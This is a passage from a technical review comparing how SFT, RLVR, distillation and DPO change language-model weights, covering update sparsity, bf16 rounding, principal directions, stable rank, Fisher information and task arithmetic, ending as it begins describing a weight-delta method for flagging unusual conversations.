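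Shen and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. The smallest 30% of weights made up 32% of the weights changed by SFT, 54% of those changed by distillation and 73% of those changed by RLVR. (Their appendix gives 50% as the usual cut-off, but the SFT figure would then be impossible, because SFT changed 93% of all weights.) Given the total number of weights each method changed, these shares mean that SFT changed nearly all of the smallest weights, distillation about 83% and RLVR about 68%. Among the larger weights, the figures were roughly 90%, 31% and 11%. All three methods changed most of the small weights and differed mainly in how many larger weights they moved past the rounding threshold.

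### Agreement between runs and the rotation experiment

The five RLVR runs that changed overlapping sets of weights all started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues measured the agreement of each pair with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one run changed. If two runs change fractions p and q of the weights independently, the expected value is

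pq / (p + q − pq)

In one middle layer, the average overlap between the weights changed in two runs was between 0.55 and 0.60 for every matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. For the query matrix, it was 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance. If each run changed about 60% of the weights, then about 44% of all weights changed in both runs, compared with 36% expected by chance.

The changes also formed horizontal stripes in the query, key and value matrices and vertical stripes in the attention output matrix. In a separate run, the rows and columns with the most changed weights at step 240 still had the most at step 1,200, while the total number of changed weights grew.

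To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues altered the starting weights without altering what the model computes. They used the symmetry inside attention heads, rotating the value matrix with an orthogonal matrix R and adjusting the output matrix to undo the rotation:

W_v → W_v R and W_o → W_o R

In the forward pass, R is multiplied by its transpose, and the two cancel. Zhu and colleagues made this change in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, also shuffled the order of the attention heads in one of them, and then ran RLVR on the altered model. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the two altered layers but stayed high in the others. They regard this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers RLVR.

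The experiment shows that the positions of the changes depend on the starting weights, but it doesn't show that RLVR avoids strong directions. The rotation multiplies a matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all its singular values, and so the strength of every direction and all the gaps in Wedin's bound stay the same.

A simpler possible explanation for the loss of overlap is a change of coordinates. With plain gradient descent, rotating the value matrix rotates its gradient in the same way, so training makes the same change in new coordinates. If an ordinary run changes one row by (0.3, 0), a 45° rotation turns that change into (0.21, 0.21), which occupies two entries instead of one. A count of changed positions would then find less overlap, even though the two models had learned the same thing. Adam doesn't follow this rule exactly, but rotation can still reduce the overlap this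 way. Rotating the second delta back before comparing it would distinguish a real difference from a change of coordinates. An SFT run on the same altered model would also help, since SFT should lose its overlap too if coordinates are the cause.

### Restricting where training can act

A stronger test is to block some of the changes and see whether the model learns less well. Zhu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLVR while freezing different sets of weights, which they chose using only the starting model. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

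| Weights that could change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The two 50% masks give the cleanest comparison, because they train the same number of weights. Training the non-principal half was about 1.5 points better at both times. The principal-only model's predictions also moved away from the starting model's more slowly than any other version's did, so part of its deficit may be due to slow learning.

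These results favour the theory, but not by much. Two of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and the table has a single run per mask. RLVR still worked reasonably well when only principal weights could change. More importantly, there are no SFT runs with the same masks, so the principal weights might be a poor place to train under either objective.

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its adapter from the strongest singular directions of the weights. If RLVR depends on avoiding those directions, PiSSA should do worse than ordinary LoRA. Over 200 steps, with several ranks and learning rates, PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA on either the Qwen model or a 3-billion-parameter Llama. At higher learning rates, it often collapsed earlier than LoRA.

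*GCPO* measures how much single steps of GRPO training, rather than the total delta, overlap with the principal subspace. On average, only 6.2% of an update overlapped in Qwen3-8B and 2.3% in GLM4-9B, which the paper presents as consistent with the off-principal account.

The average overlap may support the opposite conclusion. The paper's training method uses the top eight directions on each side (k = 8). At that k, a random update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have an overlap of about 0.4%. If the measurements also used k = 8, the average GRPO update had several times as much of its size in the principal subspace as a random update would.

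The overlap also rose sharply at times, mostly in the middle and upper layers. In the two runs the paper plots, repeated or sustained rises often came before a fall in validation accuracy. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers also took the GRPO update at step 150 of a tool-use run, made its overlapping part larger or smaller, and rescaled the whole update to keep its size in each layer the same. Accuracy fell as the overlap grew, and removing the overlap raised accuracy above the original 56.9%. Adding the same amount in a random subspace did much less harm, so the update's direction affected accuracy here even when its size was equal.

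The proposed method prevents overlap altogether. It trains a low-rank adapter of the form

ΔW = α(I − UₖUₖᵀ) BA (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

where Uₖ and Vₖ hold the top output and input directions of the starting matrix. The factors on either side of BA remove anything that reads from or writes to those directions. On a 500-problem maths benchmark, this reached 79.5% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 77.9% for GRPO with an ordinary adapter of the same rank. With GLM4-9B, the figures were 74.6% and 72.3%. These are averages over three seeds.

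When the researchers instead forced GLM4-9B's updates into the principal subspace, accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 66.5% it had before training. With a random subspace, accuracy reached only 66.5%, so the principal directions may account for only part of the lost accuracy.

These experiments are good evidence that updates along the strongest directions can do harm in GRPO training. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning avoids those directions by itself, because if it did, blocking them would have little effect. They also provide no evidence about a contrast with SFT, which the paper did not test in this way.

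### Size as an alternative explanation

Wedin's bound on rotation and the similar limit on drift are both tighter for smaller deltas, whatever the training objective, and the compared checkpoints are not matched for delta size. For example, Olmo 3's SFT deltas were at least a hundred times larger than the RLVR deltas that Shiromani measured.

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports sizes alongside the other measures, so we can check this. Six of its deltas start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two are from released RLVR models, DeepScaleR and JustRL, and the others are from SFT and on-policy distillation runs with one of those models as the teacher. The table lists them from smallest to largest. The last two columns show the percentage of changed weights that were among the top tenth of principal weights and among the smallest tenth of all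 weights. Chance would give 10% in each.

| Training | Relative displacement | Drift | Drift ÷ displacement | Principal | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.0005 | 0.000014 | 0.028 | 5.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepScaleR's RLVR | 0.0007 | 0.000020 | 0.028 | 5.3% | 29.7% |
| Distillation from JustRL | 0.0012 | 0.000036 | 0.031 | 5.8% | 22.6% |
| JustRL's RLVR | 0.0050 | 0.0020 | 0.41 | 8.4% | 14.4% |
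| SFT from JustRL | 0.0072 | 0.00014 | 0.020 | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| SFT from DeepScaleR | 0.0083 | 0.00018 | 0.022 | 8.8% | 11.8% |

As the deltas get larger, the principal share rises and the share of small weights falls, without exception and regardless of the objective. JustRL is the most informative case because its RLVR delta is nearly as large as the SFT deltas. It resembles SFT on both of these overlap measures.

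Drift doesn't separate the objectives either. Dividing drift by displacement removes most of the effect of the change's size, but only roughly, because Yu and colleagues' drift is a median over matrices and their displacement covers the whole model. After this adjustment, the two SFT deltas have slightly less drift than the RLVR and distillation deltas. JustRL's RLVR delta has far more drift than any of the others, which is the opposite of what the three-gate theory predicts.

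The other five ratios are also close to what a random delta would give. To a first approximation, a delta changes the singular values only through the part that links each input direction of the starting matrix to its own output direction. In a d by d matrix, that is d of d² possible links, so a random delta has a ratio of about 1/√d, or 0.026 at this model's width of 1,536. Low drift therefore doesn't require a mechanism that protects the singular values.

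Preference training raises a separate problem. Zhu and colleagues also examined two Llama 3 8B models, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, a related loss. Both showed small rotations, nearly unchanged singular values and few changes to principal weights. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that their account extends to reinforcement learning from human feedback. But both losses can be computed on a fixed set of answer pairs, without the on-policy sampling behind the first gate. It seems more likely that the pattern comes from small updates that stay near the starting model. SimPO's loss has no reference model to keep the trained model there, so a low learning rate and a short run may be enough.

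The agreement between RLVR runs doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either, because all five runs had the same kind of objective and the same starting model. Yu and colleagues partly fill this gap by comparing runs with different objectives. The weights changed by DeepScaleR's RLVR and by distillation from DeepScaleR overlapped 3.1 times as much as independent changes would. The same ratio was 2.6 for two distillation runs with different teachers and 2.4 for two with different data. Changing the objective left at least as much agreement as changing the teacher or the data. Using the RLVR model as the distillation teacher could have raised the 3.1 ratio, but the starting model is the simplest explanation for all three.

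### Differences that size does not remove

The best remaining evidence that the objective shapes the change is how concentrated the delta is, as measured by stable rank, which doesn't depend on the delta's overall size. In Yu and colleagues' six deltas, the median stable rank was 46 and 28 for the two SFT deltas, 16 and 12 for RLVR, and 9 and 7 for distillation. JustRL's RLVR delta had a stable rank of 12, less than half that of the SFT delta closest to it in size in the same table. Because the coefficients in GRPO cancel, one might have expected RLVR to have the higher stable rank.

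The strongest directions also accounted for more of the improvement in distillation than in SFT. Yu and colleagues kept the top 1% of singular directions in each matrix of the delta, scaled the result back up to the original size and added it to the starting model. On a set of competition maths problems, the starting model scored 29.2%. Adding the full distillation delta raised the score to 39.4%, and adding the reduced delta raised it to 41.5%. For SFT, the full delta raised the score to 38.3%, but the reduced delta lowered it to 1.7%.

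Size may still have caused that collapse. The SFT delta was 17 times larger than the distillation delta, and its top directions held a smaller share of it, so the rescaling multiplied them by more. Testing the reduced SFT delta without rescaling, or at the distillation delta's size, would show whether the directions themselves were inadequate.

Distillation can also succeed when training changes only a small set of individual weights. Yu and colleagues restarted training from the same model and updated only the weights that a full distillation run had changed. Accuracy peaked at 35.1%, close to the full run's 35.5%, while a random set of the same size peaked at 32.9%. Since choosing the set requires a finished run, this result shows that changing these weights is useful, but not why training changed these weights rather than others.

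Shen and colleagues followed the stable rank during training. It rose in SFT, fell in RLVR and stayed low, within a narrow range, in distillation. They also compared the top 16 input directions at each checkpoint with those of the final delta. Distillation was close to its final directions from the first checkpoint, whereas SFT and RLVR approached theirs more gradually. They call this early alignment "subspace locking". But the first distillation checkpoint came about a fifth of the way through a short run, so it doesn't show how the directions formed.

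They then tested whether these early directions were enough to learn from. After about 20% of training, they projected every later gradient onto the top 16 input directions found so far:

G → G V₁₆V₁₆ᵀ

Distillation did about as well as before, while SFT got worse. SFT started from the base model and had further to go, so it may have needed more directions. There was no matching RLVR run, so it is unclear whether distillation is unusual or whether most training that starts from an SFT model would behave this way.

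The most direct test changed one part of the distillation run at a time. Using only a quarter of the tokens, even a random quarter, hardly affected the stable rank. Neither did replacing the student's answers with answers written by the teacher. This counts against the idea that on-policy text gives these deltas their shape. Mixing the distillation signal with an RLVR reward did change it. For a mixing weight a between 0 and 1, the coefficient on each token was

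A = a · A_distillation + (1 − a) · A_RLVR

The starting checkpoint, prompts, optimiser and learning rate stayed the same. The stable rank followed that of the ordinary distillation run while the distillation part of the objective dominated, then diverged from it once that part became weak.

This experiment is better evidence that the objective shapes the change than any comparison of released checkpoints, because only the training signal changed. However, the evidence comes from the attention matrices of one model. The two signals also had different natural scales, so the value of a at which the behaviour changed has no general meaning. The experiment compares distillation with RLVR, so the original claim about SFT and RLVR still needs a test of the same kind.

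## The case that training settings shape the change

The best-known difference between the deltas of reinforcement learning and SFT is that reinforcement learning leaves many more weights unchanged. In the released checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15%. Later studies confirmed the gap but found that much of it depends on the number format, the learning rate and the distance the weights have moved.

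### The original claim and its revision

The figures for reinforcement learning include DPO and other preference losses. The lowest figure was for DeepSeek Math 7B, trained with GRPO, and the highest was for Eurus 7B, trained with KTO. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that this training updates a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively unchanged.

To test this, they repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The repeated models did slightly better on benchmarks than the originals, and their weights matched the originals' at 94% for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of the PRIME match was automatic because about 80% of the weights were frozen. Only about half of the weights that could change ended up at the same value. The remaining differences were all below 0.0001.

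Further experiments pointed to the training data as the cause. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made little difference (68.8% of weights unchanged, compared with 69.8%). SFT on the model's own answers left 91% unchanged, so an SFT loss can also produce a sparse delta. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only 7.7% unchanged in Zephyr 7B.

But the Zephyr figure is doubtful. Shiromani found that 26% of Zephyr's weights were identical before and after DPO. The two figures can't describe the same pair of checkpoints, because Mukherjee and colleagues used a looser test, which should have counted at least as many weights as unchanged. They may have measured from an earlier checkpoint, which would include the changes from SFT as well.

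Their test treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This works well for large weights, but a weight of 0.000004 could triple and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one of 0.1%. Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than that, so the new test counts two weights as equal only if they are identical. They found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

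The gap between SFT and RLVR therefore remained, but the range for RLVR became very wide. Five RLVR models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint kept between 36% and 54% of their weights unchanged, and the two lowest figures came from ProRL, a project that ran reinforcement learning for unusually long. In the matched pair of Qwen3-14B models, SFT had left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RLVR 68.3%.

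### How rounding hides a small step

A bf16 weight near 0.01 changes only if a single update moves it by about 0.00003, half the gap to the next value the format can store. A typical Adam step is at most roughly the learning rate, and 0.000003 is a common learning rate for reinforcement learning. A step of that size covers only a tenth of the required distance, so the weight rounds back to its old value.

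How the training program stores the weights determines whether the step is lost for good. Many programs keep a master copy in fp32 and round it to bf16 for each computation. The small steps add up in the master copy, and after eleven steps in the same direction the bf16 value changes too. Other programs hold the weights only in bf16, so each small step is rounded away and the weight stays the same no matter how many such steps are taken.

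A weight in a released model may be unchanged because training never produced an update for it, because the updates cancelled out, because their total was too small to be recorded in the storage format, or because the training program discarded each update individually.

### One step and a whole run

Two recent studies measured what happens to a model's weights in a single update. Both were done to reduce network traffic. Large reinforcement learning systems often train the model on one set of machines and generate its answers on another, so the new weights have to be sent between them.

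In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on maths problems. After each step, about 99% of the weights had the same bf16 value as before, even though about 99% had received a non-zero gradient, so most of the model was not inert during training. They predicted from the sizes of the weights and the learning rate alone that rounding would hide 95% to 98% of the changes.

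Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same update in several number formats. They used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO:

| Number format | Weights changed by one update | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 (master copy) | 99.46% | 0.54% |
| fp16 (16 bits, finer steps than bf16) | 2.43% | 97.57% |
| bf16 | 0.61% | 99.39% |
| fp8 (8 bits) | 0.07% | 99.93% |

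Nearly all of the sparsity therefore comes from rounding the weights. Four other training set-ups, including ones with different algorithms and tool-use tasks, gave almost the same bf16 figure.

These single-step figures don't show how sparse a whole run's delta will be. If each step changed a random 1% of the weights, only about 2% would remain unchanged after 400 steps. Whole RLVR runs leave far more unchanged, partly because the same weights keep changing. By the tenth update in *SparseRL-Sync*, roughly three-quarters of the changed weights had changed in an earlier update. Some weights also return to their old values. In Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run, about 8% of all weights received updates that later cancelled out.

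As small updates accumulate in the master copy, more weights visibly change. The share of unchanged weights in the PRIME run fell during training and levelled off at around 80%. But the number of training steps doesn't determine this share by itself, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps.

The distance the weights moved predicts the unchanged share much better. Shiromani reports both numbers for eleven released Olmo 3 deltas, sorted here from smallest to largest:

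| Olmo 3 delta | Relative displacement | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Think model | 0.0004 | 79% |
| RLVR from base, general | 0.0006 | 72% |
| RLVR after DPO, Think model | 0.0008 | 68% |
| DPO, Instruct model | 0.0009 | 67% |
| RLVR from base, mixed tasks | 0.0009 | 67% |
| RLVR after DPO, Instruct model | 0.0011 | 61% |
| RLVR from base, maths | 0.0013 | 58% |
| RLVR from base, instruction following | 0.0014 | 55% |
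| RLVR from base, code | 0.0015 | 53% |
| SFT, Think model | 0.150 | 1% |
| SFT, Instruct model | 0.162 | 1% |

The share of unchanged weights never rises as the displacement grows, whichever objective produced the delta. DPO and RLVR deltas of the same size have the same share. SFT also fits the pattern, but the smallest SFT delta is a hundred times larger than the largest RLVR delta. An SFT run stopped at a displacement of 0.001 would show whether SFT differs at equal size.

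Miahi and Belilovsky's results also weaken the explanation based on the training data, at least for single steps. When they generated new answers only once every 32 steps, the model trained on text from older versions of itself, yet more than 98.5% of the weights kept their bf16 values at each step.

The learning rate depends partly on the objective, though. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, whereas SFT usually tolerates higher ones. A sparse delta may therefore be a fair hint of reinforcement learning in practice, even if the loss doesn't directly cause the sparsity.

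### Does rounding explain where changes appear?

Zhu and colleagues accept that the sparsity itself is superficial. It largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that it mostly vanished in fp32 and that the model performed no better.

But they argue that precision only amplifies a real bias in which weights get updated. Their training software keeps its optimiser state and gradient sums in fp32, so rounding doesn't permanently erase small steps. At a learning rate of 0.000003, 3,000 full-sized steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.009, a change too large for rounding to hide. If a weight looks unchanged after such a run, its steps must have been very small or have mostly cancelled out. The weights that changed were also consistent across separate runs from the same model, which random noise wouldn't cause.

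This reply is right that rounding can't choose the same weights in every run by chance. However, the runs share their starting weights, and small weights show changes more easily. Suppose half the weights are small and each has a 90% chance of changing in a run, while the large half have a 30% chance. Each run then changes 60% of the weights. Even if the runs are otherwise independent, the Jaccard overlap between two of them is

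0.45 / (0.60 + 0.60 − 0.45) = 0.60

because 45% of all weights change in both. The baseline that Zhu and colleagues use treats all weights alike and would predict 0.43, so weight size alone produces a gap about as large as the one they observed for the query matrix. The percentages in this example are invented, but the figures from Shen and colleagues' RLVR run imply an even larger difference between small and large weights. Weight size could therefore account for much of the agreement between runs. To measure any remaining bias, one would compare the fp32 deltas, or compare only weights of similar size.

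There is better evidence for a real bias in the gradients. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, look at the diagonal Fisher information. For a weight i, this is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the model's own answers changes with that weight:

Fᵢ = E[ (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)² ]

The gradient for the weight is an average of the same rate of change multiplied by a training signal. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its size:

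|gᵢ| ≤ S √Fᵢ

For RLVR, S² is the variance of the reward among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If the model solves each problem in 25% of its attempts, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, and S is 0.43. A weight with √Fᵢ = 0.01 can then have an expected gradient of at most 0.0043. For SFT, S depends on how far the example answers are from the model's own, and it can be so large that the limit is of little use.

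Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on maths. The 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the weights with the largest gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance. Training only the top 0.1%, chosen before training began, gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Training random sets of the same size gave much less improvement.

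These results concern gradients and which parts of a model are useful to train, but the weight difference also depends on the optimiser. Adam's rescaling removes much of the difference between strong and weak gradients. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of optimiser strongly affects sparsity.

Shiromani measured how much of a delta's squared size falls on high-Fisher weights within each matrix, using a score that is 1 when there is no preference. In his GRPO runs with an fp32 master copy, the score was only 1.3 to 1.5. The bias that Zhu and colleagues describe may therefore be real but fairly weak in the delta itself.

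### Training with no fp32 copy

The same score can be much higher if the program never keeps an fp32 copy. Shiromani repeated his SFT and DPO runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B using the same data and seed, but with the weights held only in bf16. At the lowest learning rate, the score was between 5.5 and 14. Only small weights could move, and this alone was enough to make training appear to strongly favor high-Fisher weights.

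With Adam, a weight can't move if it is larger than about 256 to 512 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, that threshold is between 0.0013 and 0.0026. The table shows the results after 600 steps. In the runs with an fp32 copy, nearly every weight changed.

| Training | Learning rate | Unchanged, bf16 only | Displacement, bf16 only | Displacement, fp32 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
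| SFT | 5×10⁻⁷ | 99% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| DPO | 5×10⁻⁷ | 99% | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| SFT | 5×10⁻⁶ | 90% | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| DPO | 5×10⁻⁶ | 91% | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| SFT | 5×10⁻⁵ | 36% | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| DPO | 5×10⁻⁵ | 37% | 0.017 | 0.030 |

At each learning rate, SFT and DPO left almost exactly the same share of weights unchanged, although they moved the model by quite different distances. With other seeds, the share at the highest learning rate reached 46%. In these runs, the number of unchanged weights can be used to infer the learning rate but not the loss.

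Holding weights in bf16 alone also lowered leverage, the effect of a delta on predictions relative to that of a random change of the same size. At equal displacement, leverage was 1.8 to 7.3 times lower than with an fp32 copy. For example, across three seeds, SFT at a displacement of 0.002 had a leverage of 6.7 to 6.8 with bf16 alone and 31 to 32 with the copy. The number format can therefore matter as much as the differences between objectives that researchers hope to detect.

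Rounding a finished fp32 model to bf16 does much less harm than training in bf16 alone. Shiromani found that rounding changed the leverage of one DPO delta by only 3%, even though it made 48% of the weights look unchanged. A high share of unchanged weights in a released model therefore doesn't prove that the developers trained in bf16 alone.

It is easy to train without an fp32 master copy by accident. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 12 open codebases for models that control robots. Nine had a default or documented recipe with no fp32 copy. However, five of those nine trained only LoRA adapters, at learning rates high enough for a full-sized step to survive rounding.

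Omitting the copy can severely impair the training of full weight matrices. In Singh's own runs without it, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights at every step he checked. For one robot model, adding the copy raised success on a set of tasks from 89.0% to 97.7% at the default learning rate, and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a tenth of that rate. The training loss fell in both cases, so it was little help in detecting the problem. These models learned from demonstrations, so they are another example of imitation training with highly sparse updates.

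### Re-running the OLMo 2 recipe

Released models differ in more settings than number format and learning rate. To find out how much a full set of settings matters, Shiromani tried to reproduce the DPO stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose developers had published the starting checkpoint, the data and the settings.

The recipe uses a variant of DPO that averages the log-probability over an answer's tokens instead of adding it up. With |y| for the number of tokens in answer y, define

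ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) log [ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ]

The loss is then

−log σ( β [ ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻) ] )

with β = 5, whereas ordinary DPO often uses β = 0.1. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in a preferred answer by 0.01. In ordinary DPO, a 20-token answer adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the quantity inside σ, and a 200-token answer adds 0.2. In the length-normalised version, both add 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

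Shiromani ran the full recipe twice, with an fp32 master copy and the 378,301 preference pairs in two different orders. Both runs came very close to the released delta:

| | Released | First re-run | Second re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | 0.000852 | 0.000859 | 0.000855 |
| Leverage | 1,452 | 1,447 | 1,504 |
| Unchanged after rounding to bf16 | 47.9% | 47.8% | 47.9% |

The displacement matched to within 1% and the leverage to within 4%, so these measures are reproducible for a known recipe, and the order of the data hardly affects them. The individual weights may still differ, because two deltas can have the same size and leverage but point in different directions.

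He then ran a plain DPO recipe from the same checkpoint, with the ordinary loss, the public preference dataset UltraFeedback, batches of 8 pairs instead of 128, and a constant learning rate. This run produced nearly the same displacement as the released delta, but its leverage was only 237 to 311 over three seeds, about a fifth to a sixth of the full recipe's.

To find the cause, Shiromani changed parts of the full recipe and compared the results at a displacement of 0.0004. Each figure is an average of three runs, except the full recipe's, which is an average of two. The modified runs stopped after 600 or 800 of the recipe's 2,955 steps.

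| Change to the full recipe | Leverage | Times lower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,711 | – |
| Maximum length of 768 tokens instead of 2,048 | 2,804 | 1.0 |
| Constant learning rate | 2,236 | 1.2 |
| UltraFeedback data | 1,528 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary DPO loss with β = 0.1 | 495 | 5.5 |
| Constant learning rate and batches of 8 | 500 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary loss and UltraFeedback data | 707 | 3.8 |

The loss and the batch size matter most, but neither produces high leverage by itself. With the length-normalised loss, cutting the batch size from 128 to 8 lowered leverage from 2,236 to 500. With the ordinary loss, batch size made little difference in Shiromani's tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where leverage was 165 with batches of 128 and 177 with batches of 8.

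One possible reason, which Shiromani's experiments don't test, is that length normalisation gives the tokens of short answers much more weight. With β = 5, and ignoring the factor that all tokens in a pair share, each token has a weight of 0.5 in a 10-token answer and 0.01 in a 500-token answer. A few short answers could then dominate a batch of 8, while a batch of 128 would average them out.

The effect of the data also depends on the loss. The released data gave about twice the leverage of UltraFeedback with the length-normalised loss, but less with the ordinary loss (495 compared with 707). We therefore can't assign each setting a fixed share of the total effect.

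Replacing the loss in these tests changed both the length normalisation and β. Shiromani tested the two changes separately only under the plain settings, with batches of 8 and two seeds per change. With length normalisation, leverage was 614 to 853 at β = 0.1 and 256 to 271 at β = 5, so changing β alone can change leverage about threefold. The ordinary loss with β = 5 gave 182 to 197.

These differences within DPO are large enough to reverse a comparison with RLVR. OLMo 2's released RLVR delta has a leverage of 563 at a displacement of 0.0005. At about that displacement, the full DPO recipe has a leverage well above 2,000, while the plain one is probably between 300 and 400. The loss clearly shapes the delta, since swapping it alone lowered leverage 5.5-fold, more than any other single change. But the name "DPO" covers losses and settings that produce very different deltas.

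## The case that the data and the base model shape the change

Training settings explain much of a delta's size, sparsity and leverage, but less of its content, meaning which inputs it responds to and what it adds to the outputs. The training data and the base model seem to shape that content more than the loss does.

The gradient for a weight matrix is the sum over tokens of each error g times its input x. On a fixed dataset, changing the loss mostly changes the coefficients in this sum, while changing the text changes the products themselves. If the base model already predicts a text well, SFT on that text gives small errors and changes the weights little. The delta should therefore reflect whatever in the data the base model could not already predict, in directions that come from the base model's activations.

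### Adding and subtracting skills

The idea that a delta holds a skill became popular with Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They treat a delta as one long vector τ, which they call a task vector, and add a multiple of it to a model's weights θ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

A positive λ should add the skill and a negative one should remove it. They choose λ by testing on held-out data.

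"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested whether subtracting a delta, the weight change from fine-tuning, removes a model's ability at a task. It fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight tasks such as recognising digits, cars and satellite photographs. Subtracting each task's delta from the largest CLIP model cut accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over the eight tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Using a random vector with the same norm in each layer also left ImageNet accuracy at 72.9%, but lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks only to 60.9%, so the forgetting depends on the delta's direction.

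The same method worked on a language model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector left it at 4.8%.

Adding deltas combines skills. A CLIP model with two deltas added kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and one with all eight kept 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues suggest this works because deltas for different tasks are nearly orthogonal. If two deltas have equal norms and a cosine of 0.05, adding the second moves the model along the first by only 5% of the first one's length, compared with 60% at a cosine of 0.6.

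These cosines are good evidence that the data influences the delta. All eight deltas came from fine-tuning one base model to classify images, yet they pointed in almost unrelated directions. The largest cosines were between similar tasks, such as two that use satellite photographs. If the objective determined most of a delta's direction, all the cosines should have been high.

But the experiment varied the data much more than the loss, so it can't show that the loss matters little. In fact, Ilharco and colleagues define a task as a dataset together with a loss. Another of their experiments varies both. They wanted a delta for judging whether Yelp reviews are positive or negative without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They had labelled Amazon reviews and unlabelled text from both sites, so they combined three deltas:

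τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)

The two "text" deltas come from ordinary language modelling. The table gives accuracy for three sizes of T5, a text-to-text model, with each site as the target in turn.

| Target and model size | Labels from the other site | Combined deltas | Labels from the target site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, small | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
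| Yelp, base | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Yelp, large | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Amazon, small | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Amazon, base | 90.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Amazon, large | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The combination closed between a fifth and four-fifths of the gap. This suggests that moving from Amazon to Yelp shifts the delta similarly under both objectives. But rearranging the formula also suggests that moving from language modelling to sentiment labels shifts the delta similarly on both sites. If the formula held exactly, a delta would be the sum of one part from the data and another from the objective. The result supports the data view without refuting the objective view. The gains are also at most a few points, and Ilharco and colleagues tuned the sentiment part and the text part separately.

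Higher learning rates hurt the accuracy of combined models more than that of individual ones. Every experiment started from a shared checkpoint, and adding the weight differences would probably fail without one.

If a network responded linearly to small weight changes, the effects of two deltas would add up, which would explain why adding weights adds skills. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this by replacing CLIP models with their linear approximations. Accuracy after adding deltas dropped significantly, so the non-linear part of the network also contributes. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) proposes that the additivity appears in the internal features instead. At each layer, the features of a model with two added deltas are approximately a combination of the features of two models with one delta each.

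### Reading behaviours from the strongest directions

Task arithmetic uses a delta as a whole. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look inside it for individual behaviours, without any of the data used for fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

1. For each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's in the two matrices that write to the residual stream.
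2. Decompose each delta with the SVD and keep its 20 strongest output directions. A model with 32 layers gives 1,280 directions.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine with any token's activation.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

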